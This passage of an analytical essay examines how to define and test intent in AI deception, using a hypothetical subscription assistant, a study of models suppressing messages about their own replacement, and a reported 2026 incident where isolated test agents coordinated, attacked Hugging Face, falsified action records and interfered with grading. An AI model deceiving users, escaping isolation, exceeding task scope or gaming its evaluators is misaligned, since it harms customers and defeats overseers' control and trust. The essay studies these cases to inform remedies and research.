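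A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), develops the idea using biologists' work on animal signals. Its subject is *functional deception*, which means inducing false beliefs in a way that serves the system's objective, whatever its mental states. In the formal version, a signal is deceptive if:

1. the receiver's resulting action benefits the signaller, or could do so;
2. that action is a rational response to what the receiver believes; and
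3. the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's.

Measuring effects on a receiver is much easier than establishing a motive. Suppose a subscription company's AI assistant sends customers who want to cancel to the wrong page. The company could measure the effect without any theory of the assistant's intent by randomly giving half of these customers the assistant's answer and the other half the correct page. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second stay subscribed, the assistant's answer keeps 40 more of every 100 customers subscribed than the correct page does.

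Judging a system by its effects also removes some ways of escaping blame. A system that represents nothing about the people it misleads can still deceive them by Park and colleagues' definition, and so can one that has avoided learning the truth. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out that biosafety rules depend on what a pathogen can do, not on what the researcher intends to do with it. These rules apply in full even though the pathogen itself has no intentions.

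The drawback is that very different cases end up in one category. Park and colleagues include CICERO's planned betrayal, chatbots that agree with users to please them, and language models that repeat the claim that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis because people often write it. Better training text might correct the claim about knuckles, but it would not stop a system from betraying its allies to win a game.

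The 2025 survey tries to separate strategy from error with three observable signs. A signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaller rises, it recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do to the signaller's advantage. Under these criteria, a fabricated reference that happens to please one user is an error, but the survey classifies fabricated references as deception if a system consistently uses them to gain trust.

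The first of these signs is close to a test of behavioural intention, because it concerns whether the behaviour depends on the payoff. The survey therefore still relies on a notion of aims, though it doesn't refer to mental states. As with the booking system's habit, the result can depend on whether the payoff changes during a conversation or in training.

Condition 3 still requires an observer to know what the signaller believes. Like the definition for causal games, the survey's definition leaves out failed attempts, such as a false answer that a customer sees through.

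### When one route is blocked

The subscription company's experiment could give the same figures for two different assistants. One has learned that customers who can't find the right page tend to stay, so it sends them to the wrong one, while the other sends them there because it is repeating an outdated help article.

Suppose the first assistant gains 10 for each customer who stays and loses 1 for each false answer. Sending a customer to the wrong page is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and sending them to the correct page is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The assistant could also invent a cancellation fee, which would persuade half of the customers to stay and is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the customers it keeps by misdirection were guaranteed to stay anyway, the correct page would be worth 6 and the assistant would no longer have a reason to mislead them, which is why it counts as intending to keep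 them.

Suppose the company installs software that replaces the wrong link with the correct one. The first assistant starts inventing fees, because 4 is more than 2. The second assistant's customers reach the right page and cancel. An agent that intends an outcome should look for another way to bring it about when one way is blocked, but an outdated article gives the second assistant no reason to invent a fee.

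The two assistants also need different remedies:

| Remedy | Assistant that acts to keep customers | Assistant that repeats an old article |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the wrong link | Invents a fee | Customers get the correct page |
| Correct the article | Still gives the wrong page | Gives the correct page |
| Give no credit for customers kept by misleading them | Gives the correct page | Still gives the wrong page |

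The last remedy uses path-specific objectives. Either false answer would then be worth 1 to the first assistant, and the correct page would still be worth 2. The same change has no effect on the second assistant, because it was never responding to the credit.

Blocking a route is an imperfect test of intent. If an invented fee would persuade only 25% of customers, inventing one would be worth 1.5, and the first assistant would give the correct page because no remaining lie would be profitable. The end of the deception would not show that the assistant had never intended to keep those customers.

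A side effect can also return without the system intending it. Suppose a content recommender's designers remove one kind of upsetting video. If the most engaging remaining videos are also upsetting, users will be just as distressed as before, even if their distress plays no part in keeping them watching. To test whether the recommender intends the distress, the designers could add videos that are equally engaging but not upsetting. A recommender that aims only for viewing time has no reason to prefer the upsetting ones.

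A network that has only a habit won't search for a new way to keep customers, but training that rewards keeping them may produce one. If the company replaces the link and then retrains the second assistant on customer retention, the assistant may well pick up a habit of inventing fees. The company would then have to change the reward, even though the trained network intends nothing.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

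A count of past deceptions predicts future deception well only while conditions stay much the same. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, give the example of a newly trained model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. It may care less about continuing to run, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any procedure that people have set up. Both explanations fit the shutdown results, but they predict different behaviour when the model faces a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown procedure.

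The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently. Six were "strategic", meaning they affected how useful the misbehaviour would be to a system with goals of its own. The others included the date and instructions to consult people.

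The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that giving a model a goal and implying that people's goals conflicted with its own each raised the odds of misbehaviour by roughly half, which would raise a rate of 20% to 27%. The feature closest to the counterfactual test, whether the misbehaviour would achieve its intended result, wasn't among the four with the largest effects. The study therefore gives only modest support to the view that the models misbehaved in order to get those results.

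AISI also acknowledges that a goal conflict might matter for more than one reason. A model might delete a message to further its own goal, or the conflict might just make the opportunity to delete it more noticeable. In the first case, we would expect the model to try something else if it couldn't delete the message.

Subjective intention is the most useful definition for prediction, because an agent's beliefs and utilities together imply what it will do in situations nobody has tried. However, researchers seldom know either. Behavioural intention requires only experiments, but these show how a system responds to only the guarantees tested. Predicting its behaviour in a new situation still requires guessing its beliefs and utilities.

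Those experiments can also mislead through what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario until a model deceives someone, then add a sentence guaranteeing the outcome. Deception will probably become less common whatever sentence they add, because they chose the original wording for its unusually high rate of deception. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by developing their scenarios on randomly chosen combinations of features and models. Researchers testing for intent could do the same, including the guarantee in half of the trial versions.

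### Choosing a remedy

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. This looks like sabotage, but the agent might have made a mistake. The company has to respond either way, but sabotage calls for a different response than a mistake does.

They practised telling such cases apart on several models. In one test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email seeking investment for a company, and found a document showing that the company's main client used its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. This fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, and to about 3% when they removed several possible reasons for the warning together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after they had removed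 some of the stronger reasons.

Alice's gift to charity poses the same difficulty, since she would still make it if only one of its benefits were guaranteed. Removing one reason at a time can make a real reason look irrelevant, and the behaviour would continue if a developer dealt with only one reason. Asking the model would not have helped much either, because its answers endorsed many motives at once, and the motive that appeared most often wasn't the one with the largest effect.

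Behavioural intention is the best guide to a remedy when a system has an aim, because the test identifies a change that would alter its behaviour. Testing a frozen network and then retraining it can also show whether the network is pursuing the outcome or the training process is rewarding it. But Aditya and Gerson warn that it can be hard to know what a change to a prompt has changed, as with GPT-4 and the explosives. The test is also little help with plain mistakes, since finding that an assistant doesn't intend to mislead anyone won't lead the company to the outdated article.

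Measuring effects is still necessary after the repair. In the subscription example, the count of wrong links would fall to zero, but customers would start hearing about a fee that doesn't exist. The company would notice the problem only by checking what customers believed or how many stayed.

### Assigning liability

For compensation, it often makes sense to start from the harm. Customers who paid for an unwanted month lost the same amount whichever assistant they dealt with. The usual questions are whether the assistant caused the loss and whether the company took reasonable care, and neither depends on what the assistant intended.

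Whether safety needs a notion of intent matters most for harms that no one intended. A model that repeats a medical misconception may mislead thousands of people without anyone, including the model, intending it. Oblique intent would cover such a harm only if someone foresaw it as virtually certain. If liability always required intent, many of the people misled would have no claim.

Park and colleagues wanted regulators to act before harm occurred. They proposed treating every AI system capable of deception as "high risk" or worse, which would require risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight. This avoids arguments about intent, but almost any capable language model can deceive someone, so the category would barely help regulators identify the most dangerous systems.

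Punishment is different, because a company that deliberately trained its assistant to mislead customers deserves a harsher penalty than one that forgot to update an article, and a rule based only on effects would treat them alike. Subjective intention and oblique intent are closer to the standards of criminal law, but the intent that matters here is mainly the company's. Showing that the assistant misleads customers in order to keep them is useful evidence, because it raises the question of who rewarded it for that. But it doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted customers misled, since they might have rewarded retention without thinking about how the assistant would achieve it.

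### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that an agent's reasons can matter a great deal. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, many of them impossible to complete in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release.

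OpenAI first said that the agents were after solutions to the test, as summarised in iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. In August, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research judged instead that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Better protection for the solutions might prevent a repeat if the agents wanted solutions, but explaining the rules and removing the impossible tasks would make more sense if they wanted to know about the scoring.

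Part of the evidence resembles a case where the outcome is already guaranteed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any of their tasks, yet they went on to attack Hugging Face, so getting those answers can't have been their reason. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and would fail them for cheating. They may have been looking for worked solutions that used the permitted method, which they still lacked, although many were already confident that none existed.

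METR also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons for joining. The labeling agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, so at least 86 transcripts had both labels. When asked for each agent's primary motive, they chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or transcripts in about 30%.

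These figures are only suggestive. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. Written reasoning may also misrepresent what drives behaviour, which is why Anthropic compared transcripts with nearby runs when it studied models sabotaging research. However, METR found no sign that the agents tried to disguise their reasoning, even though the agents experimented with falsifying records of their actions.

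The agents' responses to obstacles are further evidence that they were pursuing a passing score. They worked on several routes to it, including altering those records and interfering with the grading. One coordinating agent hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have stopped running.

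The agents expected the scorer to examine how they obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set it up to do that, so they could have passed by just submitting the answers. Information about the scorer was valuable to them only because of this false belief, which makes subjective intention a better fit than a definition based only on the real environment. A count of successful deceptions would also miss their attempts to fool the scorer, because the scorer formed no beliefs about their methods and so could not be deceived about them.

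To check METR's judgment, researchers could rerun the situation in a sealed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face, and guarantee each outcome separately. Some agents would receive full details of the scoring before they could join the attack, some would receive worked solutions and earlier transcripts, and some would receive both. A control group would get the same amount of irrelevant material. The possible explanations predict different results:

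| What the agents already have | They wanted scoring details | They wanted solutions or transcripts | Either was reason enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | Join | Join | Join |
| Scoring details | Don't join | Join | Join |
| Solutions and transcripts | Join | Don't join | Join |
| Both | Don't join | Don't join | Don't join |

If agents joined even with both, they must have had another reason. The AI analysis labelled 44 of the 100 agents as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help their peers. One agent recognised that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

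The experiment's scorer should actually check how agents obtained their answers. Otherwise, agents who learned how it worked would submit the answers they had and stop, which would show that they wanted to pass but not what they had wanted from Hugging Face. The researchers should also test agents one at a time, giving each the same recorded messages from other agents, because in a live group a few agents staying out could persuade the rest to stay out too.

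The main obstacle is access. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it even to its own researchers. For now, outsiders could run the experiment only on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved and may have acted for different reasons than the prototype did.
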